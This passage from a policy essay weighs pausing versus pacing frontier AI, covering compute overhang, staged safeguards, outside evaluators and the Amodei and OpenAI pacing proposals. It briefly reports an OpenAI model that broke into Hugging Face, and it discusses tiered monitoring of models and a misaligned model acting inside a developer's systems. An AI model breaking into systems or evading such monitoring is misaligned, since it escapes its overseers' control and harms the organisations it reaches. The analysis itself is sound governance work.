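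The argument for building powerful AI sooner has three main steps. First, gradual progress is safer than sudden jumps, because researchers can use each generation of models to help align the next. Second, progress is more likely to be gradual if powerful AI comes soon, while few companies can build it and few unused chips have accumulated. Third, a month of safety research is worth more once very capable systems exist to study, so it makes sense to accept less time before they exist in exchange for more time afterward.

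One commenter on the essay guessed that pausing for six months now would mean losing three months later on, because computing power would keep growing during the pause. The pause is then worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter guessed that, for alignment research, a later month is worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, the pause loses five times as much value for that research as it gains.

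The size of the jump depends on the length of the delay. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, with hardware and better methods each contributing a factor of three. If research on methods also stops, three times as much computing power would be available after a one-year halt, and about 8 percent more after a 25-day halt. OpenAI's two pauses could hardly have caused a dangerous jump, but a long moratorium on training might if chip production continued.

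The argument may also be out of date. In 2023, the later period when extra time would be most valuable was still in the future. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this period may have begun, in which case slowing down now would, by the same argument, gain the most valuable kind of time. One commenter objected from the start that the speed of the transition depends mainly on the technology, not on companies' choices. Another pointed out that chips come from a fragile supply chain, which a few participants could slow. A limit on chips, or a steady limit on the pace of training, would avoid much of the build-up that a complete halt creates.

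### Cheap measures early, costly ones later

A developer can reduce the harm from both errors by giving each measure its own trigger. If a measure costs C and would prevent harm H, it is worth using once the chance of danger exceeds C/H. Suppose the harm is 100, detailed logging costs 1 and delaying a release costs 30. The developer should then start logging once the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent and delay the release once it exceeds 30 percent. With a single threshold for both, the developer would start logging too late or delay the release too early.

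OpenAI's High and Critical levels already work as stages of this kind, and its monitoring applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Simple detectors check every token, and automated investigators, which use more compute, examine only what the detectors flag.

Staged safeguards fail when the developer misjudges which stage it has reached, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. The least burdensome measures should therefore apply to every frontier model without waiting for a trigger. More burdensome measures that take a long time to build need a separate, earlier trigger to start preparing them.

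### Who checks the alarm?

Outside reviewers can make alarms more believable and denials harder to sustain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the same dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The report defends California's approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This makes acting early less risky, because the first rules mainly produce information and lawmakers can revise them.

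Review takes time, however, and a quick review may miss a lot. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could follow a model during training instead of starting when a report appears. Their independence would still depend on who pays them and who can remove them. Public oversight is also hard to judge so far because the US government has not released details of its voluntary review process, according to Axios.

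### Shared rules

If every leading developer has to wait, none loses ground to the others by waiting. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same), and control over the pace of the frontier.

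The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. According to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he wrote that he should have described the car as slowing to 85 instead of 50.

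The table adds up the waits over six generations of models, a number Häggström uses for illustration. It also compares each wait with the 29 to 83 days METR took to publish each of its four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments.

| Waiting period | Total over six generations | METR reviews finished within the period |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic now) | 12 weeks | None of four |
| 60 days (lower proposal for the law) | About 12 months | One of four |
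| 90 days (upper proposal for the law) | About 18 months | All four |

The totals overstate the delay, because staff could keep doing research with older models during each wait. A two-week wait would be useful mainly as a trial of the procedure. A ninety-day wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before it helped build its successor, if they got access at the start.

Investors did not seem to mind the voluntary steps. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors will punish any restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is relevant to the costs of each error, since Amodei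 rejects a full stop partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would lie or what evidence would satisfy the check.

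OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity gives companies a common scale, but further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is hard to refute until OpenAI names a threshold.

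Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for slower development. A shared limit on the pace of development tends to benefit whoever is ahead by preserving their lead. This is a reason for legislators and independent experts to set the terms, but a weak reason to have no limit.

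Rules for developers can't do much about models whose weights are already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Fixing software faster and detecting epidemics earlier, for example, would reduce the harm if a warning came too late, and would still be useful if the warning proved false. Neither measure depends on correctly estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive or when alignment will be ready. Both would do less against a misaligned model inside a developer's own systems, where the damage could begin before anyone outside knew about it.
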